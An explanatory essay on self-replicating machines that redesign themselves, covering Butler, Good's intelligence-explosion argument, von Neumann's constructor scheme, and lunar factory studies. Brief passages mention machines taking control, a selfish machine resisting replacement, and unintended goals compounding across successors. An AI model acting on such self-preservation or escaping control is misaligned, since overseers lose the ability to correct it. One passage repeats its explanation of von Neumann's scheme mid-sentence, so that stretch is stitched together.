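# Runaway self-improvement of a self-replicating machine, and what it could become over centuries

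## The thought experiment and what it assumes

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, including the description needed to build the next copy. Engineers have proposed such machines as a cheap way to set up industry in places that are hard to reach, such as asteroids. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems partly to understand living ones, have written simple self-copying programs and let them evolve. Physical machines are less developed, and *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea, described the hardware work on self-copying factories as mostly concepts and prototypes.

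In the thought experiment, the self-replicating machine can also change its own design, and it has several centuries in which to do so. Suppose engineers place one machine on a site with plenty of sunlight and ore. The machine is a small factory that digs, smelts, casts, assembles and computes. Its memory holds its complete design, including its software. The engineers switch it on and leave. The machine builds a second factory like itself and copies the design into the new factory's memory, and then both go on building. At some point one of the factories works out a change, such as a furnace that wastes less heat, writes it into the design, and builds its next copy to the new plan. Occasionally a factory redesigns the computer that works out the changes. The first machine, from which all later ones descend, is called the seed, and the question is what its descendants could be like after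 three hundred years.

### More copies, better copies, and better ways of making them

In that story, the machine makes more copies (replication), makes better copies (improvement), and becomes better at making better copies (compounding improvement). Any of these processes can stop while another continues, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

Replication alone produces machines no better than the seed, but it can produce very many of them. Suppose each machine takes a year to build one copy and then starts on another. One machine becomes two after one year, four after two, 1,024 after ten, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. This growth is exponential, meaning that the number of machines multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The doubling time, T, is the time the number takes to double, which here is one year. After a time t, one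 seed becomes 2^(t/T) machines. Nearly all of them are built by copies, since the seed working alone would bring the total to only 31 after thirty years.

Machines can improve without growing in number. A machine could build one better successor and then scrap itself, keeping the population at one forever. The speed of improvement depends on the generation time, which is the time needed to find a change, write it into the design, build the new version and see whether it works. Generation time can be very different from doubling time. A factory that copies itself every year might need ten years to find a change worth making, so a century would bring ten new versions. If each version smelts 10 percent more ore per day than the one before, the tenth smelts about 2.6 times as much as the seed did, which is useful but not very alarming.

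But smelting more ore does not help a machine think of the next change. Improvement compounds only when the changes make the machine better at improving itself, so that each version finds larger changes than its parent did, or finds them sooner. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors shorten the next round of design, from two years to one, then to six months, and so on. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers also mentions a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. In that case, plain copying can help with improvement, because a thousand copies can try a thousand changes at once.

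Engineers have good reason to distinguish these processes, because many engineers want one of them and fear another. Taylor and Dorin distinguish machines that copy themselves faithfully, machines that evolve as they reproduce, and "maker-replicators", which make other goods on command as well as more of themselves. People who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a hazard and look for safeguards against it. A machine that redesigns itself on purpose is a further case. In the closing chapter of the book, *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin trace that idea to science fiction and write that they know of no serious scientific investigation of it.

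### From Butler's letter to the seed factory

The idea began with replication alone. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch that produced another watch like itself as it ran. The copies were exact, so the watches never improved, and Paley concluded that the first one still needed a designer. Improvement became part of the idea with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, read the book soon after it appeared, and on 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

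Butler compared the lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern and found that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" while plants and animals had advanced slowly. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The machines in the letter do not reproduce unaided. People build, fuel and repair them, and Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as that dependence lasted. He allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, in a manner "we are hardly yet able to conceive". He advised destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

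Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon*, Butler dropped the requirement that a single machine copy itself. He likened a complicated machine to a city or a society, and asked how many machines had been made without help from other machines. This is why the "machine" of the thought experiment can be a whole factory, or a group of factories that together build every factory in the group.

Others soon filled in the missing parts. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club about a learning machine that "might make others like itself". Its descendants would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest. This is blind variation, in which random changes to a design are kept or lost by selection. In 1879 George Eliot had a character foresee machines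 with "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

In later fiction such as S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) and Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), machines design their own offspring instead of changing by accident. This is directed redesign, in which a designer chooses a change in advance by predicting its effect, and these writers saw that such changes could speed up further change. Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958) returned to blind variation. An inventor releases one self-copying robot crab on an island, with heaps of metal for it to eat, and expects competition among its descendants to produce a better weapon. The competition does produce one, and one of the larger descendants kills the inventor after detecting the metal in his false teeth.

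Scientists were by this time seriously asking similar questions. In 1957 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked how simple a workshop could be and still grow into a complete industrial plant. He thought future engineers might plant factories and only supply them with raw materials and energy. In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked a Moscow audience whether machines could reproduce and, in the process, evolve into machines "of a higher degree of perfection". He saw no objection in principle for anyone who regards living things as material systems. Taylor and Dorin, who collected all these cases, credit John von Neumann with showing in theory, some years earlier, that a machine can build something more complex than itself.

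### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the standard statement of compounding improvement. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that a good enough machine could be put to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed to educate such a machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). With the steps that Chalmers supplies, the argument is as follows.

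1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that better machine, and to each one after it.
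6. So, if every machine does what it is capable of, there will be a series of ever more intelligent machines, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Chalmers ends the quotation there, omitting Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which appears in a longer excerpt in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Good then remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction.

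Chalmers also gives a more cautious form of the argument, with three premises. The first is that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of desire to proceed, or deliberate prevention. The seed in the thought experiment can redesign itself from the start, so most of the dispute about it concerns the third premise, that a modest lead in ability grows into an enormous one.

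Unlike Butler's machine, Good's only designs, and somebody else builds. It need not multiply either, and Good thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. The thought experiment combines the two traditions by assuming a machine that can design and that owns a factory for making more machines like itself.

Good's mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which each version of a system helps make a more capable next version, which is then better at the same work. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". The broader definition also covers a process in which people still do part of the work.

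In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. The boundary is hard to draw for a trained AI system, with its data, graders and human engineers. It is easier to draw in the thought experiment, where the self is everything a copy must contain, namely the factory and its description.

### What the story takes for granted

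Much of what the story assumes is in the words "complete" and "plenty". The machine must make every part it needs, from the furnace lining to the computer chips, using only what lies around it, which includes ore and sunlight but no spare parts. A replicating system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply without outside help, and the story sets closure at the maximum. This is a strong demand, since copying is easy when the surroundings supply most of what is needed. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the example of a yawn, which reproduces very well in a room full of people. Taylor and Dorin insist that nothing is strictly self-reproducing, because the result always depends on both a structure and its environment.

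The thought experiment also assumes that a better design always exists and that the gains do not dwindle to nothing over three centuries. Good recognized that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, he wrote, people would have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful" for storing and finding information, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

The machine must also be able to find these designs. It can search by blind variation, building altered copies and keeping those that work, or by directed redesign, which requires some understanding of why the present design works. With either method, it must reliably tell better versions from worse ones and find the next change within a tolerable generation time.

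The thought experiment also assumes that energy, material and room don't run out, and that neither the machine nor anyone else stops the process. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. People might also stop the process, so in the thought experiment the engineers leave.

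### Why this is a question about catastrophic risk

An ordinary machine's size and running time limit the harm it can do, but a self-replicating machine has no such built-in limit. With a doubling time of one year, a population that covers one percent of the available ground covers all of it in less than seven years, so a danger that looks small can leave little time to respond. Every copy also carries the description, so one survivor is enough to start the population again. Taylor and Dorin warn that carelessly managed physical self-replicators could do catastrophic damage to the environment and threaten the existence of species, "including our own". They expect runaway copying to be harder to guard against at the scale of molecules than of factories.

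Improvement adds another kind of danger, because the later machines are not the ones that people designed and tested. In 1951, Turing already expected machines to outstrip human powers and, at some stage, "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places his remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. An error in that aim would pass from each version to the next. Anthropic gave the same warning about AI models in 2026, saying that unintended goals "could compound as the models build their successors" (quoted in The Information).

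The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the whole hypothesis, describes its stakes in similar terms, as a break in history after which human fate "depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents" (Thorstad 2024). Some leading AI researchers took the possibility seriously enough to address it in the Asilomar AI Principles, which they drew up at a meeting in 2017. The principles call for strict safety and control measures on any AI system designed to improve itself recursively.

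## How a machine can build something more complex than itself

The seed in the thought experiment carries a complete description of itself, and its descendants are supposed to become more capable than it is. Both ideas face old objections. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann answered them with a design for a self-reproducing machine in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

The regress objection is that a machine cannot contain a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, then a description of that, and so on without end. The description's size is also a problem. When von Neumann later planned a machine on a grid of squares, his way of writing descriptions needed at least two squares for every square described. A machine filling a 10-by-10 area would need a description of at least 212 squares,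 which cannot fit into 100.

The other objection is that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. Von Neumann reasoned that if machine A can build machine B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B and equipment to interpret it and carry it out. So A has everything B has and more, and complexity should fall with every generation. This seems true of factory machinery, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. But living things produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complex.

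### A description that the machine uses twice

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts. About a dozen simple kinds of part would be enough. One version had four parts for handling signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The size of the parts is a matter of judgement, because parts as capable as living organisms would leave nothing to explain, while using atoms as parts would turn the problem into one of chemistry. The machine's parts come ready-made, but a factory on bare ground would not have such a supply.

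Von Neumann modeled the design on Alan Turing's universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine given a description of it. Turing's machine only writes marks on a tape. Von Neumann wanted a machine, now called a universal constructor, that could build any machine in a given class from a description of it.

Let φ(X) stand for the description of a machine X, written in a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. The design has three devices:

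- A, the constructor, builds X from loose parts when it has φ(X).
- B, the copier, makes a second copy of any description, whatever the description means.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on at the right times, puts the copied description into the new machine, and cuts the new machine loose.

None of these can reproduce alone. Together they can, if they have the description φ(A + B + C). A full cycle goes like this:

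1. At the start there is one machine with its description, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on A. Using φ(A + B + C) as instructions, A builds another A + B + C, which has an empty place for a description.
3. C switches on B, which copies φ(A + B + C). The copy goes into the empty place.
4. C separates the new machine from the old one and sets it going.

There are now two machines of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), and each can begin the cycle again. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) describes a version in which the constructor destroys a description as it reads it. The copier therefore has to make three copies, one for the constructor to use up, one for the offspring and one for the parent to keep. With only two copies, the parent could not reproduce again.

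This avoids the regress because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three devices. It does not have to describe itself, since B copies it for the offspring. B can be a fixed, fairly simple device and still copy a description much longer than itself. Von Neumann also checked that the argument was not circular. An engineer can finish designing A, B and C before anyone writes their description, and writing it does not change them.

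A machine that copies itself from a description doesn't have to inspect itself part by part. Inspecting a working machine means probing it, which may set parts of it going and change the thing being copied. A description stays still, and it can be a single line of marks, which is easier to follow than parts connected in every direction. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine that tried to work out its own description by inspecting itself would run into logical paradoxes.

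Living cells do something similar. As Rocha points out, a cell translates its DNA into proteins and also copies the DNA, untranslated, for its offspring, and von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, but added that a natural gene probably holds only general cues, whereas his machine needs the whole plan.

### Adding a device to the description

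So far the offspring is as complex as its parent. This shows that complexity need not fall, but not that it can rise. Von Neumann admitted that the constructor alone doesn't settle the matter, because the description φ(X) is as complex as X on any reasonable view, and two copies of a description are no more complex than one.

The next step is to change the description. Let D be any extra device that A can build from the available parts. If the parent has the description φ(A + B + C + D), then

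In John von Neumann's scheme, a self-replicating machine has three parts: a constructor (A) that builds a machine from its description, a copier (B) that duplicates the description, and a controller (C) that operates the other two. If this machine is given a description, φ, of itself plus a new part D, it builds the larger machine and supplies it with a copy of the description: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). The new machine has every part its parent had as well as D, and it can use the description to reproduce.

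The arrow means "produces". The offspring has all its parent's devices plus D. It also carries a description of all its devices, so its own offspring will have D too. If someone then adds a device E to the description, the next generation will have both D and E. Such machines can keep gaining devices and become more complex without limit, while A, B and C stay the same, because a constructor that can follow any description can follow a longer one.

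A sceptic can reply that the complexity was there all along, since the parent's tape already described D. That is true, and it means that the important question is how D gets into the description. An engineer could write it in. It could also appear through blind variation, which Rocha shows in the same symbols, with D′ for an accidentally altered D:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′).

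Only changes to the description are inherited. If a parent's D gets a dent, the offspring's D has no dent, because the constructor builds from the tape rather than copying the parent. The effect of a change also depends on where it is on the tape. Von Neumann noted that if the passage describing the extra device changes, the altered machine can still reproduce. A change in the passage describing A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. He expected most random changes to be lethal.

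The scheme also allows directed redesign. D could be a computer that works out changes and writes them into the description before the copier starts. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding logical devices that alter the description in response to what has happened to the machine, so that its offspring inherit some of its experience. He thought this was a step in the right direction but needed much more analysis.

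The improvements that matter most to the self-replicating factory change its constructor, the machinery that builds the next factory, so an error in one can end the line. A furnace that wastes less heat is one example, because the factory uses its furnace to build its successor. One safeguard is to add the new furnace while keeping the old one running beside it, and to delete the old one from the description only after some generations have used the new one successfully. This takes extra time and material, but it keeps a working constructor in every generation.

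### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines above a minimum level of complexity can reproduce themselves or even build more complex machines, while those below it can build only simpler ones. In 1949 he guessed that this minimum was in the millions of elementary parts and that complexity could grow explosively above it, ten years before Good predicted an "explosion" of machine design.

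The threshold is less firmly established than the rest of the argument. The scheme shows that there are machines above it, but not where the boundary is or that everything below it must degenerate. The figure in the millions was a guess. Von Neumann also had no measure of complexity, which he called "complication". In the 1948 lecture he said he had been "rather vague and confusing, and not unintentionally at that". He later said that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it. He hoped that worked examples would eventually lead to a proper definition, as they had for energy and entropy in physics.

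He had two rough measures of complexity in mind, and they can give different results. The cruder one is the number of parts. The other is how difficult and involved the machine's operations are, which is closer to what people mean when they worry about runaway machines. If D is only some girders welded to the side of the factory, the offspring has more parts than its parent but can do nothing new. A longer description gives a machine with more parts, so the scheme guarantees growth by the first measure, but growth by the second depends on what D is.

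### Langton's loop and the working versions

To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann replaced the reservoir with a cellular automaton, an idea he took from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. His automaton is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. A machine in this grid is a pattern of states, and it builds another machine by extending an arm into blank cells and setting their states one by one.

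Von Neumann died in 1957 with the work unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, one machine with its tape would occupy about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time. The computer scientist E. F. Codd reduced the number of states per cell to eight, but his machine was still as complex as a modern digital computer.

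Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, asked how little organization a machine needs to copy itself. With a suitable rule for the grid, a single "on" cell soon becomes five, but the copying is due entirely to the rule. Most researchers had excluded such trivial cases by requiring a self-reproducing machine to be a universal constructor, able to build anything described to it. Langton objected that this also excludes every living thing, since nobody has shown that any organism can do that. He proposed instead that the machine must direct the copying itself, and must use its stored information both as instructions and as something to copy.

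Langton's own machine meets that requirement and fits into an area of 10 by 15 cells. It is a small square loop with an arm, and its description travels round the loop as a train of eight signals. Where the arm joins the loop, every signal splits into two copies. One continues round the loop, and the other goes down the arm and takes effect at the tip. Six of the signals each lengthen the arm by one cell, and the last two make it turn left. Each trip round the loop therefore builds one side and one corner of a new loop, and four trips build all of it. The arm then runs into itself and closes, the signals that are still arriving become the new loop's description, and the two loops separate. After 151 ticks there are two identical loops. If they are left running, they form a colony that spreads like a coral reef, with reproducing loops at the edge and dead ones in the middle.

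Langton faced the problem of the oversized description too. Under Codd's rules, the instruction to build one cell occupied six cells, so a loop could not hold the instructions for a loop of its own size. Langton saved most of the space by describing only one side of the loop and using that description four times. He saved the rest by changing the rules of the grid so that each signal did more, which in effect moved part of the building work into the loop's surroundings.

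Von Neumann's machine first ran in 1994, some forty years after he designed it. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the version Pesavento made with R. Nobili, which slightly extends the original rules so that signals can cross and single marks are easier to store. The machine uses its tape in two ways. It copies the tape one mark at a time, regardless of what the marks mean. When it builds, it reads the marks in groups of five. Most groups give the state of one cell in the new machine, while a few move the arm or switch the machine to its next task.

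Because the machine is rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults, Pesavento considers such machines poor models of living beings. Rocha replies that this confuses the computer versions with the theory, which does not depend on how anyone builds A, B and C. Cells follow the same scheme and are robust, partly because the genetic code has 64 "words" for only 20 amino acids, so many errors do no harm. An engineer could add similar redundancy to a machine. Even in cells, though, changing what a word means is likely to be fatal, and Rocha suggests that this is why the code hardly varies among living things.

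### What von Neumann proved

McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argues that von Neumann's main question was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves in a general and open-ended way, with no limit on the growth. Self-copying was only part of the answer, so the fact that Langton's loop can reproduce with a few dozen cells doesn't mean von Neumann's enormous machine was wasted effort. The loop passes Langton's own test, but McMullin still tentatively regards it as trivial. Its description covers only one side and one corner of a loop, and has no section for an extra device.

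McMullin also says that solving the problem would require exhibiting a class of machines, from simple to very complex, in which changes to the description lead from any machine to the others. Every machine in the class should also be able to reproduce, since natural selection could not work on it otherwise. Von Neumann's machines form such a class. They share the same A, B and C and differ only in D, so there is a path from the simplest of them to any machine that A can build, and no machine along the path has to be sterile. This is the strongest reason to take the thought experiment seriously, because it removes the objection that a machine's descendants can never be more complex than the machine was.

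Even as a matter of logic, the proof has an important limit, because A can build only what its catalogue of parts allows. As Rocha notes, a description means nothing apart from the parts it refers to. The design also leaves out fuel, and it has no way to repair damage, which *From Idea to Reality* lists among the gaps between it and a physical machine.

The proof also gives no reason to expect changes to be improvements. Changes can make machines simpler as well as more complex, and a shorter description is as easy to copy as a longer one. Von Neumann asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but he left the question open because he had no satisfactory definition of efficiency.

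An early experiment suggests that reproduction and inherited change are not enough by themselves. In 1953, on von Neumann's computer at Princeton, Nils Aall Barricelli began studying numbers that copied themselves along a row of squares and sometimes changed where two copies collided. He had already tried the simplest rules by hand on graph paper. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that the numbers adapted to their surroundings and then settled down, and that Barricelli concluded they would never become more than numbers, however often they mutated. Groups of numbers that reproduced together appeared only after he changed the rules so that no number could copy itself without help from another.

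## Making every part from raw materials

Von Neumann's machine builds its copies from ready-made parts. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, their report on a NASA summer study, remark that the machine gets these parts free and that they are already fairly advanced. In an extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by putting the last fuse into a robot that somebody else had built. The seed in the thought experiment has only ore and sunlight, so it has to make the fuse, the rest of the robot, and every tool needed to make them.

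### What full closure requires

Freitas and Zachary (1981), in *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory*, divide a system's closure, or self-sufficiency, into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can process materials in every way needed to build a copy of itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work itself. A factory that people control remotely lacks information closure, even if it makes all its parts. A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and ore, but it gathers them without help.

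The parts list makes matter closure difficult, because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list requires, on average, r new parts elsewhere in the factory. A list of N parts then grows to N + rN + r²N + …, which equals N/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. Designers can lower r by using the same few screws, motors and alloys everywhere. Even with a finite list, the factory must make enough of each part quickly enough.

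The industrial economy as a whole can make all its parts from raw materials, since its machines are all made by other machines in it. Freitas and Zachary note that nobody knows how small an economy could be and still do this.

They also worked out why the last few percent of the materials cost the most. For each chemical element n, they calculate how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to build one kilogram of factory:

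R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

Here O_n is the element's share of the finished factory, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. If a metal makes up 1 percent of the factory but only 0.1 percent of the soil, and the plant recovers 93 percent of it, the factory has to process about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The same soil can yield all the elements in turn, so the element with the highest R_n determines how much soil the factory must dig.

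A factory made of the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory to get all its materials from the soil (full closure), while one designed around 18 elements would need 45. Either factory could reach 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less. The remaining 10 percent is mostly elements that the factory needs in small amounts and that are scarce in the soil.

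Silicon is plentiful in almost any rock, but turning it into computer chips is difficult. According to Ellery (2016), in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, a modern chip foundry costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex physical and chemical processes, with a large stock of reagents. The factory can reuse reagents such as acids many times, but it always loses some and has to replace them from nearby materials. Precision bearings are difficult to make from scratch because the grinding machine that finishes them also runs on precision bearings.

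Chips, bearings and instruments are also light, which makes them tempting to import. Engineers call such imports "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary cite studies of space manufacturing in which vitamins made up between 4 and 10 percent of the total mass.

### From the seashore to the Moon

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed a machine that would copy itself from natural materials. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calls this the first known suggestion of a practical use for self-replicating machines. Moore doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's version, which would be useful only as a demonstration. His own "artificial living plant" would take its materials from air, water and soil and its energy from sunlight, using a solar battery or a steam engine.

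Moore thought the seashore would be a good place for the first self-replicating machine. The air would provide nitrogen, oxygen and argon, the sea would provide hydrogen, chlorine, sodium, magnesium and sulfur, and the beach would provide silicon and "possibly" aluminum and iron. The machine would turn these into wires, gears, screws, relays, pipes and tanks, and assemble them into another machine. People could then harvest the machines for their magnesium, as they harvest trees for mahogany. Moore suggested making the machines migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could easily collect them. He admitted that an ordinary automatic factory would be much simpler to design, but its output would stay constant, while the self-replicating machines would multiply.

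Moore gave no masses and did not explain how the machine would refine its raw materials. His parts list includes relays but no microchips, which did not exist yet, so his machine would not have needed to make them, as a modern one would.

NASA's 1980 study filled in much of what Moore had left out. Its seed is a 100-ton factory, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon, and it unfolds into a disk 120 meters across. As Freitas and Zachary describe it, five paving robots first melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots then dig up soil and carry it to a chemical sector, which separates the minerals and uses hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. A fabrication sector casts parts in molds, cuts the most precise ones with lasers, and makes electronics. An assembly sector fits the parts together, and mobile robots install the results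 at the edge of the disk, so the factory grows outward. Radio beacons guide the robots that work outside. A roof of solar cells covers the factory and provides about 1.7 megawatts.

A central computer runs the factory. The team estimated that describing the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That now fits on a cheap memory stick, so storing the description is the easy part of information closure.

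After a year of unpacking, the seed makes 100 tons of its own components per year, enough for one copy. The team chose the mass and replication time as trial values, then checked whether they were plausible. Power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary call the figures crude and the design a proof of principle. There was some reason not to make the seed much smaller, since an acid plant that works properly has a mass of at least a ton, and the design needs two.

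At 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, full materials closure would mean processing 4,500 tons of soil for each 100-ton copy. This calculation covers only the supply of elements, and a factory with enough silicon may still be unable to make a chip. Freitas and Zachary suggest that it may be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 percent closure and import the rest. At 95 percent closure, each copy needs 5 tons from Earth, so a thousand copies need 5,000 tons.

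### Approaching closure in stages

That growing cost is a main reason Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues insist on eventual full closure in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). In their model, the mass of imports grows exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even the tiny chips become too expensive to launch. They propose starting with equipment that cannot copy itself and reaching full closure over six generations.

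The first set of machines has a mass of about 7.7 tons. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate by remote control. The machines it builds are made of poorer alloys, so they have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare them to machines of the 1700s. In their scenario, the lunar industry would advance from that level to present-day technology in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

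Electronics are the last parts to be made locally. The second generation imports complete electronics boxes. The third builds circuit boards and simple components, which brings it to 90 percent of its electronics by mass, but still imports chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and raises the share to 95 percent. The fifth makes its own chips and reaches 99 percent, and the sixth imports nothing.

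The whole process takes about 20 years and 12 to 41 tons of cargo, depending on how fast the machines work. The slower version ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots, and the faster one with up to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots.

These results come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts per hour, but commercial printers at the time managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that rate a generation could take ten years instead of two, while machines wear out and the operators' wages add up. Metzger and colleagues propose printing molds and casting most parts in them, which is much faster.

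The model is less informative about chips. The percentages for electronics are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered in the spreadsheet, and nothing in it shows how a lunar workshop would build a lithography machine. The model also leaves out the cost of developing the technology. The plan is therefore a good argument that imports can be small if the industry can make chips, but it leaves the original problem of how to make them unsolved.

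### Leaving out the chips, or bringing them along

Ellery avoids the problem by designing a lunar machine without chips. The design limits the variety of materials, parts and processes, even if the results are old-fashioned. The main material is iron, extracted with hydrogen at 900°C from ilmenite, a common lunar mineral. Adding tungsten to the iron makes tool steel, and adding a little silicon makes magnetic steel for motors. The alloy for electrical wire is about half iron, and the rest is nearly all nickel and cobalt. Nickel, cobalt and tungsten are scarce in lunar soil, so the machine would look for the remains of metallic asteroids. Its plastics would be silicones, which need little carbon, and it would use them only where necessary, such as for flexible insulation.

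For electronics, Ellery returns to vacuum tubes, which control current with a hot wire inside a glass or ceramic envelope. They are simple and can be very durable. One BBC transmitter tube ran for more than 232,000 hours. The machine would print small circuits for particular jobs, each imitating a few nerve cells, instead of building a general-purpose computer. Ellery tested the idea with a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles.

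The other essential part is the electric motor. Motors drive lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and wheels, so Ellery argued that a 3D printer that could print a complete motor could produce almost any machine. Nobody in the project had printed a complete motor when Ellery wrote. The first prototype suffered from friction between its rough plastic parts, and a metal version turned only about once a second. A later design used printed steel layers for the motor's core, but the struts joining them let unwanted currents through, and the wire still had to be added separately. Ellery still saw no fundamental obstacle and concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach".

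The machine would still import sodium and chlorine, as ordinary salt, because both are scarce on the Moon and the chemistry depends on them. Ellery considers this an advantage, since people could stop the machine from copying itself by withholding the salt.

Giving up chips is a more serious limitation for the thought experiment. Colossus, the wartime British codebreaking computer, had 2,400 vacuum tubes, while a modern chip has billions of transistors. Ellery accepts that the restriction rules out present-day computers and software. Such a machine might copy itself for centuries, but it could do little directed redesign, which needs a computer able to predict the effects of a change. Unless it got chips from elsewhere, it would have to rely mainly on blind variation.

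*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that carries modern electronics with it instead of making them. It mines asteroids with a robotic arm, mixes the metal powder with a binder to make a kind of clay, and prints parts from the clay. The 5-kilogram printer uses 50 watts. The probe can make its structures, its antenna and most of its mechanical parts, but not computers, sensors, radios, wiring, solar cells or laser optics.

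In Borgue and Hein's mass breakdown, 47 kilograms of the probe are replicable and 23 are not, so they round the replicable share to 70 percent. The first probe therefore has to carry about 23 kilograms of parts for every planned descendant, and replication stops when these run out. Borgue and Hein estimate that such probes would pay off for missions that need more than about a dozen spacecraft. That would be a useful saving in launch costs, but it could not lead to runaway growth.

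### What engineers have built

Nobody has built a self-replicating factory, as *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) confirms. Existing machines do part of the job, and people or other factories do the rest.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer whose name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", can print its own plastic parts. Ellery notes that it can't print its metal rods, fasteners, motors, electronics or sensors. It also can't assemble itself, find raw material or generate power. It has copied itself many times only because its owners buy the other parts and assemble them.

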